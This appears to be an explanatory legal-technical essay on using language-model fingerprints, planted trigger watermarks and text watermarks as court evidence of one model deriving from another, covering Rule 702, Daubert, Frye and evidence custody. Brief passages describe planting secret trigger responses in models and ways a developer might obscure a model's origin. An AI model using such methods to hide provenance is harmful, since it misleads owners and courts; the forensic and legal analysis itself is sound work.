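# Model fingerprints and watermarks as courtroom evidence that one AI model derives from another

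## How one AI model can derive from another, and what the tests look for

Model fingerprinting and watermarking are techniques for recognizing an AI model after it has left its developer's control, even when someone has altered it or built something new from it. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, in its internal numbers or its behavior, while a watermark is one the developer adds on purpose. Much of the current research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are expensive to train but cheap to copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a reported cost of over $100 million for training GPT-4.

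Disputes over the origin of models already happen. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which a team released a model called Llama3-V that it had built from another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. After public scrutiny, the team admitted this and withdrew the model. If an accused company admits nothing, the accuser has to prove that one model derives from the other, and a fingerprint or watermark is one form of evidence it can offer. The accuser's model is called the source model, and the accused model is called the suspect model.

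### Weights and training

A language model works on text in small units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a given text, the model's architecture and weights determine these probabilities. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how its parts connect. The weights are the numbers used in the calculation. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion of them. Many companies use nearly the same architecture, often a public one, and pay to produce the weights.

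Before training, the developer fills the weights with random numbers, and the model produces gibberish. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in real text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The developer doesn't choose the individual values that result, and many other sets of values would work about as well. Two developers who start from different random numbers therefore end up with different weights, even if they use the same architecture and data. This also affects what the models write, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which models trained on identical data could still be told apart by their output.

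All of the tests rely on this fact. If the weights of two models agree closely, position by position, a shared starting point explains the match far better than coincidence does, although someone still has to measure how similar unrelated models are.

### Ways to build one model from another

Starting from weights that somebody else has trained saves most of the expense of building a model. The usual method is fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) defines this as taking a model's existing weights as starting values and adjusting them until the model gives higher probability to a chosen set of examples, such as customer questions with good answers. A cheaper variant leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers to add to them. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lets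 uploaders name the model they started from, but the entry is optional and the site has no way to verify it.

Continued pretraining goes further. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a broad mass of text, and a second developer can resume it with new data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Kimi on a large body of text, mostly code, and then putting it through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that score well. The reinforcement learning updated all the weights. Cursor also added some new layers, trained from scratch, to make the model answer faster. Even with these new layers, the finished product derives from Kimi K2.5 because its training began with Kimi's weights.

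In merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them position by position. The merged model's weights are a blend of the originals, so it has more than one parent. Ogawa and colleagues leave merging out of their family trees because each model in such a tree has only one parent.

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights that contribute little and keeping the rest. Liu and colleagues list it among the ordinary changes made to a model after release, along with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

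Developers can also make a model larger by upcycling, which turns an ordinary ("dense") model into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the new model has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which of them will process a given token. In the basic recipe, given in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), the developer copies the weights of the dense model's block into every expert, copies nearly everything else unchanged, and starts only the router from random numbers. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the enlarged model at first gives the same output as the small one if the set-up is suitable. The experts then become different from one another as training continues.

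Developers enlarge models this way to improve performance. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA enlarged its own Nemotron-4 15B and trained it on a trillion tokens. The enlarged model scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.3% for the same model given the same training without the enlargement. Some recipes preserve less of the original. The recipe in *Marco-MoE* (2026) replaces a random selection of the inherited weights with new ones drawn from a bell curve with the same average and spread, so that the experts will differ from one another. The motive is ordinary engineering, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin might well do something similar.

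In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate its replies. Unlike the other methods, distillation copies no weights, so it works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through an API, a service that returns a model's replies to prompts. According to earlier work cited in *Watermark Basins* (2026), queries alone are enough to reproduce much of what a model does.

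AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and most leading providers forbid outsiders to do it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, CNN, 2026). By the end of October, similar allegations had emerged about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

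Public argument tends to blur the difference between distilling a model and copying its weights. Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. That may be a fair description of the value lost, but it is technically wrong, and an accuser who took it literally and asked for a comparison of weights would probably find nothing. Research papers can blur the difference too. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a distilled student model as "derived" from its teacher. It is safer to use "derivation" only when one model takes weights from the other.

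One model can have ancestors of both sorts. In *TextSeal*, a study from Meta, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen2.5-3B, a small public model from Alibaba, and trained it on the answers of a DeepSeek model. The resulting student derives from Qwen and had DeepSeek's model only as its teacher.

### Three kinds of test

The most direct test compares the weights of the two models. The developer of the source model doesn't have to prepare anything in advance, but the examiner needs access to both models' weight files. If the suspect model is a commercial service, its owner normally keeps those files private. Some methods of this kind examine the signals inside each model as it processes chosen inputs, which usually requires the same access.

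A behavioral comparison needs only query access to the suspect model. The examiner sends prompts to the models and measures how similar their replies are. Again, the developer need not have done anything before release. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites results in which such tests did significantly worse than tests with weight access, because replies vary between runs while stored weights stay the same. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, reports that comparisons using hand-written or random prompts are not very reliable once somebody has modified the suspect model further. Some services offer an intermediate level of access by reporting the probability the model gave to each token, which provides more information than the text alone.

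The third kind of test looks for a planted mark. Before release, the developer trains the model, or edits its weights, so that it answers a secret prompt (the trigger) with a particular reply that other models would not give. Later the developer sends the trigger to the suspect model and checks for that reply, so query access is usually enough. A developer can also write a mark into the values of the weights themselves, but then the examiner needs to see the weights. Both methods require the developer to have planted a mark before release, which, as Hu and colleagues point out, rules them out for models already published without one.

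Experts use the word "fingerprint" differently. Liu and colleagues use it only for features that nobody planted, while Xu and colleagues also use it for planted ones. One well-known method of planting a trigger is called "instructional fingerprinting". So a lawyer who reads that an expert found a model's fingerprint in the suspect model still has to ask whether someone planted it. If someone did, the accuser will need to show what was planted and when.

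### Model watermarks and text watermarks

A model watermark marks the model itself, while a text watermark marks the text the model writes, usually so that someone can later recognize it as machine-written. Google's Gemini uses a text watermark called SynthID.

Sander and colleagues build theirs on an older scheme. At each step the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. Without the key these numbers look random. The software raises each number to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token, and picks the token with the highest result. If one token has probability 0.9 and the number 0.4, and another has probability 0.1 and the number 0.9, the results are about 0.36 and 0.35, so the software picks the more probable token. When two tokens are equally probable, the one with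 the higher number always gets the higher result. Anyone who holds the key can recompute the numbers for a finished text, without using the model, and check whether they are higher than would be expected by chance.

This type of mark is in the software that serves the model, not in the weights. Someone who takes the weights and runs them with ordinary software gets unmarked text, so Xu and colleagues conclude that such watermarks cannot trace a model. Finding the mark in a document is evidence of which service produced it, but not of who holds a copy of the model.

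An opponent may try to exploit either of two exceptions. One is that a developer can train a model to produce watermarked text whatever software runs it. The watermark is then stored in the weights and passes to models built from them, although Xu and colleagues report that further training quickly degrades it.

The other exception is distillation, where a student that trains on marked text can pick up the mark. In the Meta experiment, the DeepSeek model wrote marked solutions to math problems, and the researchers trained the student on 2,352 of them. The bias of the secret key appeared in the student's predictions. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the student had inherited no mark, was as low as 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. These conditions favored detection, because the researchers knew exactly which texts they had trained the student on and could run the student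 on those texts token by token.

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) try to produce this effect by using a stand-in for the student to choose the tokens that should leave the most detectable trace after training. Despite the paper's title, their method is a text watermark. Even a clear result from such a test would be evidence that one model learned from another's output, and would have no bearing on whether anybody copied weights.

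### What a match leaves unproved

An accuser who says "they copied our model" makes four claims: the two models are related, the suspect model derives from the source model rather than the reverse, the defendant did the deriving, and the defendant broke a rule by doing so. A technical test provides direct evidence only of the first.

Similarity between two models does not show which one derives from the other. Either may have come from the other, or both may have come from a third, which is common when many developers fine-tune the same few public models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) considers disputes in which each side says that the other's model came from its own, and proposes using the weights to infer which model came first. The number of outliers, weights with unusually extreme values, tends to grow while a model trains on broad material and to shrink while it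 specializes.

Ogawa and colleagues use token probabilities instead. A child model inherits its parent's improved fit to the parent's training examples and then adds an improvement of its own, so the difference between the two can indicate which is the parent. On 25 small family trees that they built, their method picked the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 12 to 17% for random guessing. But they gave it the actual training examples, a list of the training tasks and the identity of the oldest model in each tree. Few litigants will have all three, and even with them the method was wrong about one time in four. Dated training records look like a better basis for proving which model came from the other. A planted mark is better evidence of this than a similarity score because it began as one developer's secret, but its owner still needs a record showing that the mark was planted before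 the suspect model existed.

The third statement is about people. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face under the account name "miqudev". The chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. A perfect comparison of weights would link any model built on that file to Mistral, but it could not show whether the builder was the employee who leaked the file or a stranger who downloaded it a week later. Companies also hire outside vendors to fine-tune models for them and, as Ogawa and colleagues note, often can reach the finished model only through an API. Such a company may not know which model its vendor started from.

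As for the fourth, Cursor's report confirms that Composer 2 derives from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor did the work. In March 2026, Moonshot AI responded to reports about this by congratulating Cursor and describing an "authorized commercial partnership", in a post reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026). The Llama3-V team also built on someone else's model, but it eventually admitted a violation. A test could return the same kind of match for either pair of models.

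## What courts ask of a scientific test

In a US federal court, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert's result, a question lawyers call admissibility. If the judge admits it, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own experts, and the jury then decides how much weight the result deserves. A judge who finds the method unreliable can exclude even a striking result, so an accuser with little evidence besides a fingerprint match could lose the case before trial.

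### Rule 702

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert opinion. Courts usually set it out before they rule on an expert, as the judge did in the patent dispute *Valve Corporation v Rothschild*. The witness must be an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The side that calls the expert, known as the proponent, must then show the judge that four things are more likely true than not:

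- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact (part a);
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data (part b);
- it comes from reliable principles and methods (part c);
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case (part d).

Suppose an expert compares the weights of two models and reports that one derives from the other. Part (b) covers the files the expert received and the control models, which are known to be unrelated. Part (c) covers the fingerprinting method in general, and part (d) covers how the expert applied it to these two models.

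A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that judges were already supposed to apply that standard. But many courts and litigants, he writes, had been leaving the requirements for the jury to consider when weighing the testimony. The amendment also reworded part (d) to make judges check that an expert's conclusion doesn't go further than the method allows. According to the official note, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong.

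Judges still disagree about how strict to be. Crouch (2026), in *Federal Circuit Finds Its Spine*, describes a January 2026 appeal, *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, about spinal surgery patents. The trial judge had let two experts testify, then threw out their testimony mid-trial, one of them for a survey with questionable methods. The appeals court reversed, and the majority thought that criticisms of the survey's method were for the jury to weigh. Judge Prost, dissenting, wrote that this approach contradicted the 2023 amendment and would weaken trial judges' control over experts. The stricter reading has more support elsewhere. IADC's *Supplement to Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (2026), prepared for an association of defense lawyers, lists the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits among the regional appeals courts that apply the rule as its drafters intended. An objection that an expert tested too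 few control models might therefore keep the result out of one court but only give the jury a reason to doubt it in another.

### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

Rule 702 doesn't define "reliable". For that, judges turn to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court listed five things a judge may consider:

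- whether the method can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

The Court meant the list as a guide, and no single factor is decisive. Judges don't always recite all five. For example, a California federal court ruling quoted in Mondaq's *A Recipe For Exclusion* lists every factor except standards.

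*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician who blamed chemicals at work for his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may reject an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. An expert can't close that gap on say-so alone, as Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) puts it. The Court also told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge's decision unless the judge had abused their discretion, so a party that loses at the first hearing can't expect a fresh look on appeal.

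Joiner would matter in almost any derivation case. An expert may have excellent data showing that two models are related, and conclude from it that the defendant copied the plaintiff's model. That conclusion needs its own support, because a match alone doesn't prove copying.

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had examined a burst tire by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. The Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers and those who rely on experience, and let judges choose which Daubert factors fit. An accuser therefore can't avoid these questions by calling model fingerprinting engineering instead of science.

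In the California litigation over heavy metals in baby food, a dietitian used hypothetical menus written by the plaintiffs' lawyers to estimate how much lead and arsenic children ate. Nobody explained how the lawyers had picked the products. The judge called the menus a "black box", thought it at least as likely as not that the lawyers had chosen products for their high metal content, and excluded the testimony. A derivation expert who lets the client's lawyers choose the prompts or the control models would invite the same objection, because selected prompts can make two unrelated models look alike and badly chosen controls can make an ordinary level of similarity look extraordinary.

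### A valid method and a valid use of it

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reviewed forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, bite marks and DNA. Its report distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner could carry it out properly, did so in the case at hand, and described the strength of the result correctly. The two correspond roughly to parts (c) and (d) of Rule 702.

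PCAST insisted that only measurement could settle the first question, and that long use in court and the confidence of experienced examiners were no substitute. It considered a claim that two samples look alike scientifically meaningless without an estimate of how often such claims are wrong. It accepted human fingerprint analysis as foundationally valid, but warned that the false-positive rate was higher than jurors were likely to assume. In one of the two studies it relied on, the rate could have been as high as 1 in 18.

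Courts don't have to follow PCAST, but its distinction is useful for AI models because the second question is easy to overlook. A test may have performed perfectly on lightly fine-tuned models, while the suspect model has gone through a trillion tokens of further training. The published accuracy then doesn't establish how well the test works on the suspect model.

### What one court accepted from DNA software

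*United States v. Gissantaner*, a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, is a helpful precedent because it concerned software that gives a statistical answer about origin. Police in Michigan found a pistol in the house of Daniel Gissantaner, who could not legally possess it because he had a felony conviction. The gun carried a mixture of DNA from three people that an analyst could not separate by eye, so the state laboratory used a program called STRmix. It calculated that the DNA data would be 49 million times as probable if Gissantaner had contributed as if he had not, a figure called a likelihood ratio. The trial judge excluded the result, and the appeals court reversed.

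On error rates, the court relied on a peer-reviewed study that compared mixtures with the DNA of about 300,000 people known not to be in them. STRmix correctly excluded these people 99.1% of the time. The court also noted that most of the wrong inclusions had low likelihood ratios, far below the 49 million in this case. It accepted that the method sometimes failed, but wanted to know how often the software wrongly included someone and whether those errors came with likelihood ratios as high as the one before the court.

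The defense objected that the developers of STRmix had written much of the research supporting it. The court replied that peer review requires independent reviewers, not independent authors. It pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and to the software's use in dozens of American laboratories, including the FBI's. PCAST, however, had wanted several groups with no connection to the developers to evaluate such programs. Based on the studies available in 2016, it accepted them only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's share was about 7%. The appeals court was not persuaded that this made the method inadmissible, and it left most complaints about how the laboratory had used the software to the jury.

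An accuser in a derivation case could cite Gissantaner to argue that a company's own validation studies can count. But the court in that case relied on STRmix's long published record and its wide use by people who didn't own it. The decision also came two years before the amendment to Rule 702, so an opponent can argue that a judge must now look harder at how the expert applied the method.

A court can admit a method's results even when the method has no known error rate. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a money-laundering case, a federal judge in Washington admitted the results of Chainalysis Reactor, a program that groups Bitcoin addresses by probable owner. The company had no statistical error rate for the program, but investigators had checked its results against other evidence many times. The developer of a derivation test could try to build a similar record, but there are still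 few disputes in which somebody later learned the truth about a model's origin.

### Frye states and England

Some American states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, use versions of a test older than Daubert. It comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit results from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under Frye, the main question about a new scientific method is whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The judge can rely on specialists' agreement instead of evaluating the error rates personally. This tends to hurt new methods, including good ones. With model fingerprinting, the parties would also dispute who counts as the field, because machine-learning researchers as a whole may have no view on a method that a few dozen specialists know well.

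A New York court applied this test to a chatbot in *Matter of Weber* (2024), discussed in Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026). A financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation and couldn't remember the prompts. The judge entered the same calculation into Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should be subject to a Frye hearing.

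English courts exclude much less expert evidence. A party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client who pays. Most civil cases have no jury, so a judge can hear doubtful evidence and give it little weight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) reports two examples from this year. In *Cornwall Council v M and F*, a social worker had let an AI tool write an entire report from her notes, and the tool's comments about the wording were still in later reports. The judge couldn't give her evidence significant weight. In *Abbott v MOD*, the judge gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could find out how the tool had reached its results.

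Judging by Abbott, if a company keeps its detection method secret, an English judge might well hear the evidence but could then ignore it. Experts in England may soon have to explain more in advance. In November 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of their reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026), the declaration should include enough about the methodology for the court to scrutinise it effectively.

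### Experts who use language models in their tests

A behavioral comparison of two models can produce thousands of replies, and an expert may want to use a language model to write the prompts or judge how similar the replies are. That adds another system whose reliability the other side can challenge. I found no 2026 ruling on a derivation test, but one pending dispute is closely related.

Authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML in California over the use of pirated books to train AI models. One of the plaintiffs' experts used a language model as a judge to test whether another model had memorized their works. The defendants argue that prompting ChatGPT and repeating its answers isn't expertise (Mealey's, *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert*, 2026). The plaintiffs answer that he is an expert in how such models work and that using one for testing is no reason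 to exclude him (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). The judge has not decided, and a hearing on motions to exclude two experts, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, is set for December 18, 2026 (PayAuthors, *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML*, 2026). A detailed ruling would probably be the best guide so far to how a federal judge treats one model's opinion of another.

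Other courts have looked at what the model did for the expert. In a 2025 New York case about an axe whose head had come loose, an expert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT how best to attach an axe head. The judge admitted his testimony because the expert had used ChatGPT only to confirm an opinion he already held, according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. A model that scores the replies in a derivation test contributes much more to the expert's conclusion, so its accuracy would have to be proved separately. Drug & Device Law Blog quotes a court that found an algorithm inadmissible under Rule 702 where the expert offered only "his own untested conclusion" that it suited the case.

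A court can also exclude an expert for careless work. In August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded one whose report cited academic articles that an AI tool had invented, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026).

Federal judges have split on whether the opposing party may see an expert's AI prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an expert had used GPT-4o to filter Shell's documents for relevant ones, according to the law firm Dechert. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts, reasoning that they were part of the expert's methodology. The district court later put the order on hold while it considers an objection, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). In September, a judge in Nevada protected an expert's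 questions to an AI system but ordered him to produce the case summaries it had written for him. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) reports that this expert had used AI for research and drafting.

The Nevada ruling would probably not help an expert testifying that one model derives from another who wanted to hide the test prompts, because those prompts are the experiment and the defendant can't repeat it without them.

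### Proposed Rule 707

The federal committee has also been considering a separate rule for AI evidence. It is concerned that a witness could run a system and present its output while knowing nothing about how the system works. Rule 702 covers experts and may not clearly apply to such a witness. Under the proposed Rule 707, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a human witness's testimony to the same conclusion would have to meet them.

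According to the National Law Review, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft. The Department of Justice, which thought Rule 702 already covered the subject, voted against it. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many people objected that "machine-generated" was too broad, and one group of trial lawyers feared the rule would apply to routine evidence such as location data.

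On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal. It had a new draft, printed in full in Furman's report, that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests. The committee chose to consult technical and legal specialists before publishing anything again.

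In Boston on October 15, panelists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports. By November 3, Overley (2026) reported in Law360, a legal news service, that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Rule 707 is not law and may never become law.

This matters less for a fingerprint test if an expert runs it and testifies about it, because Rule 702 then applies. Furman's report confirms that the rule covers experts who rely on AI to reach a conclusion, and neither draft of Rule 707 would change that. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Bellin agrees that experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable and that the gap concerns other witnesses. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* adds that most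 AI-generated evidence reaches court through experts.

Rule 707 could matter if a company offered a similarity score through an employee who had only run the program. Even then, the parties might argue about whether the program was AI. The new draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A trained classifier that labels a model "derived" would probably qualify, but a script that calculates the correlation between two lists of numbers looks more like ordinary software. An accuser who can call an expert should do so to avoid this argument.

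The draft rule's explanatory note is useful even if the rule is never adopted, because it lists what the committee expects a judge to examine. The list includes whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of its developer have evaluated it, whether the opposing party can get access to it, and whether someone could reproduce its output. Under the note, judges would usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

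### Admissibility is not proof

In a civil case, the judge and jury apply the "more likely than not" standard to different questions. Under Rule 702, the judge uses it to decide whether the expert's method and its application are reliable. At the end of the trial, the jury uses it to decide whether the accuser's whole claim is true, on all the evidence. A judge could properly admit a weight comparison, and the jury could accept every number in it and still find for the defendant because both models might come from the same public ancestor. After admitting the comparison, the judge can also end the case before the verdict if no reasonable jury could find for the accuser on the evidence it has heard.

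This second standard, the preponderance of the evidence, applies to most civil claims, including ordinary claims of copyright infringement or breach of contract. A few civil issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more demanding. In a criminal case, such as a prosecution for stealing trade secrets, the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that courts don't translate into a percentage. Rule 702 is the same in civil and criminal trials, so a judge could admit the same test in both, and a civil jury could find it sufficient when a criminal jury would not.

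When a company asks for an emergency order to stop a rival from selling a model, judges often consider evidence that they wouldn't admit at trial. A test that helps win such an order may therefore still fail a full challenge later.

### Questions for a derivation test

Applied to a test for whether one AI model derives from another, the Daubert factors lead to these questions:

- On testing, has anyone run the method on pairs of models whose true relationship was known but hidden from the examiner, including pairs altered as heavily as the suspect model may have been?
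- On peer review, have reviewers outside the company that built the test examined the version used in this case, and have other researchers had the code and models they would need to repeat the results?
- On error rate, how often does the test report derivation for unrelated models that share an architecture, training data or a distillation teacher, and how often does it produce a score as high as the one in this case?
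- On standards, did a written procedure fix the prompts, the control models and the threshold for a match before the examiner saw any result from the suspect model?
- On general acceptance, do specialists who have no stake in the method use it to decide where a model came from, and do they accept it for the kind of access and the kind of alteration at issue here?

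## Securing the models and the record before any test is run

Rule 702 covers the test and the expert's opinion. The accuser must also show that the files and replies the expert worked from are what it claims, and that nobody has altered them since. The record that shows this is called the chain of custody. For the burst tire in Kumho Tire, it could have been a short list of the people who held the tire. A model is harder to track because its owner may replace it without notice and the accuser may only ever see its replies.

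The standard American guidance on digital evidence is NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, known as SP 800-86. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in 2006, mainly for security teams, and it doesn't bind courts. It divides the work into four stages:

- In collection, the examiner identifies, labels and copies the data, and checks that the copies are accurate.
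- In examination, the examiner extracts the relevant parts. With a model, this means reading the weights out of their files and putting them into a form that software can compare.
- In analysis, the examiner draws conclusions, or decides that the data don't support one. A derivation test belongs here.
- In reporting, the examiner explains what they did and considers every plausible explanation, which in a derivation case includes a public ancestor that both models share.

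When evidence may be used in court, NIST recommends keeping a log of every person who held it, what they did and when. Examiners should store the original securely, work only on copies, and record each tool they use so that someone else can repeat the process.

According to the guide, examiners should consider how quickly each source of data could disappear. In a derivation dispute, a model behind a commercial service will usually disappear first, so it makes sense to record its replies before accusing anyone. Delaying the accusation is also risky, because a company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when it can expect a lawsuit. An accuser should therefore send a written demand to preserve the weights soon after finishing its first queries.

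### Weight files

If the suspect model is public, the examiner can download it. They should note the site, the account that uploaded the model, the exact revision and the date, and save the license as it stood that day, because the uploader can change the model or its license later.

If the weights are private, the accuser normally has to sue first. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then lets the accuser ask to inspect, copy and test the defendant's files, and a judge can order this if the defendant refuses. The request has to be specific. A company may hold dozens of versions of one model, including checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and compressed versions for customers. The earliest checkpoint is often the most useful because it has had the least time to change from its starting point.

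The examiner then computes a cryptographic hash of each file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Large models come in many files, so the examiner lists the name, size and hash of each and then hashes the list.

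The log should also give the file format and the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each weight. Converting a model for a test can change both, so every converted copy needs its own entry and hash.

If the hash on the day of the test equals the hash on the day of collection, the expert tested the file that the examiner collected, but the match doesn't show that the defendant ever offered this file to customers. A dishonest defendant could hand over an older or unrelated model, and every later hash would still match. To connect the file to the product, the accuser needs other evidence, such as deployment records that list the same hash, testimony from an engineer, or hashes that a neutral person takes of the files on the live server. The expert can also run the produced file and compare its replies with ones logged earlier from the public service.

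### Different hashes, same ancestry

Two files with different hashes can contain the same model. Saving weights again with newer software may change only the metadata (descriptive information at the start of the file). In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted one public model with two versions of the same program and got identical weights but different metadata. An examiner can detect this by hashing each tensor (a block of weights) separately as well as the whole file.

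Quantization changes a model's weights but not where they came from. Liu and Tsai also found that quantizing one model in the same way on two computers can give different results. Three of the four types of quantized file they made differed between a Mac with an M4 chip and a Linux machine with an x86 processor, though repeated runs on one machine always gave the same file. The cause was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. The difference in rounding occasionally led to a different scale for a block of weights, which changed the stored numbers. For the type whose quality they measured, the effect on the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

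A defendant can't disprove derivation by showing that the hashes differ. But if the suspect model is just a quantized copy, an expert can quantize the source model the same way and check whether the hashes match. A match would be far stronger evidence of derivation than a similarity score, since an unrelated model wouldn't reproduce billions of rounded weights.

The difficulty is knowing how the other side quantized the model. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, and none recorded the computing environment that produced the files. They tried to reproduce eight files from four of these collections, and the published information was enough for only one. Once they supplied the compiler setting and the precision chosen for each tensor, they reproduced the weights of seven of the eight on an x86 machine.

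Some quantization also depends on a calibration file, which records how important each weight is. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same model and text, but got slightly different values throughout. Quantizing with their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. So an accuser should ask in discovery for the original calibration file, the software version and the settings. Without them, failure to find an exact match means little. The method won't work if the defendant fine-tuned the model before quantizing it.

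### A model behind an interface

When the accuser has only query access, the log is the evidence. For every query it should contain:

- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions the examiner added, and the full reply as the server sent it, including error messages;
- the date and time, the web address, the account and the company operating the service;
- the model name the examiner asked for and the name the server returned;
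- every setting, including the limit on length and the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favors the most probable tokens;
- the token probabilities, if the service reports them.

The examiner should also keep failed and unhelpful queries in the log. Otherwise, the accused party can object that the accuser picked only the good results. If the examiner hashes the log at the end of each day and deposits the hash with an outside timestamping service, later edits will be easy to detect.

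A version name is weak evidence of which model answered. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider offers a particular model. They compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten providers. They couldn't confirm these changes. Two of the providers they contacted didn't answer, and two said they couldn't share details. The 19 endpoints from OpenAI showed no change, so an expert shouldn't assume that every service changes its models.

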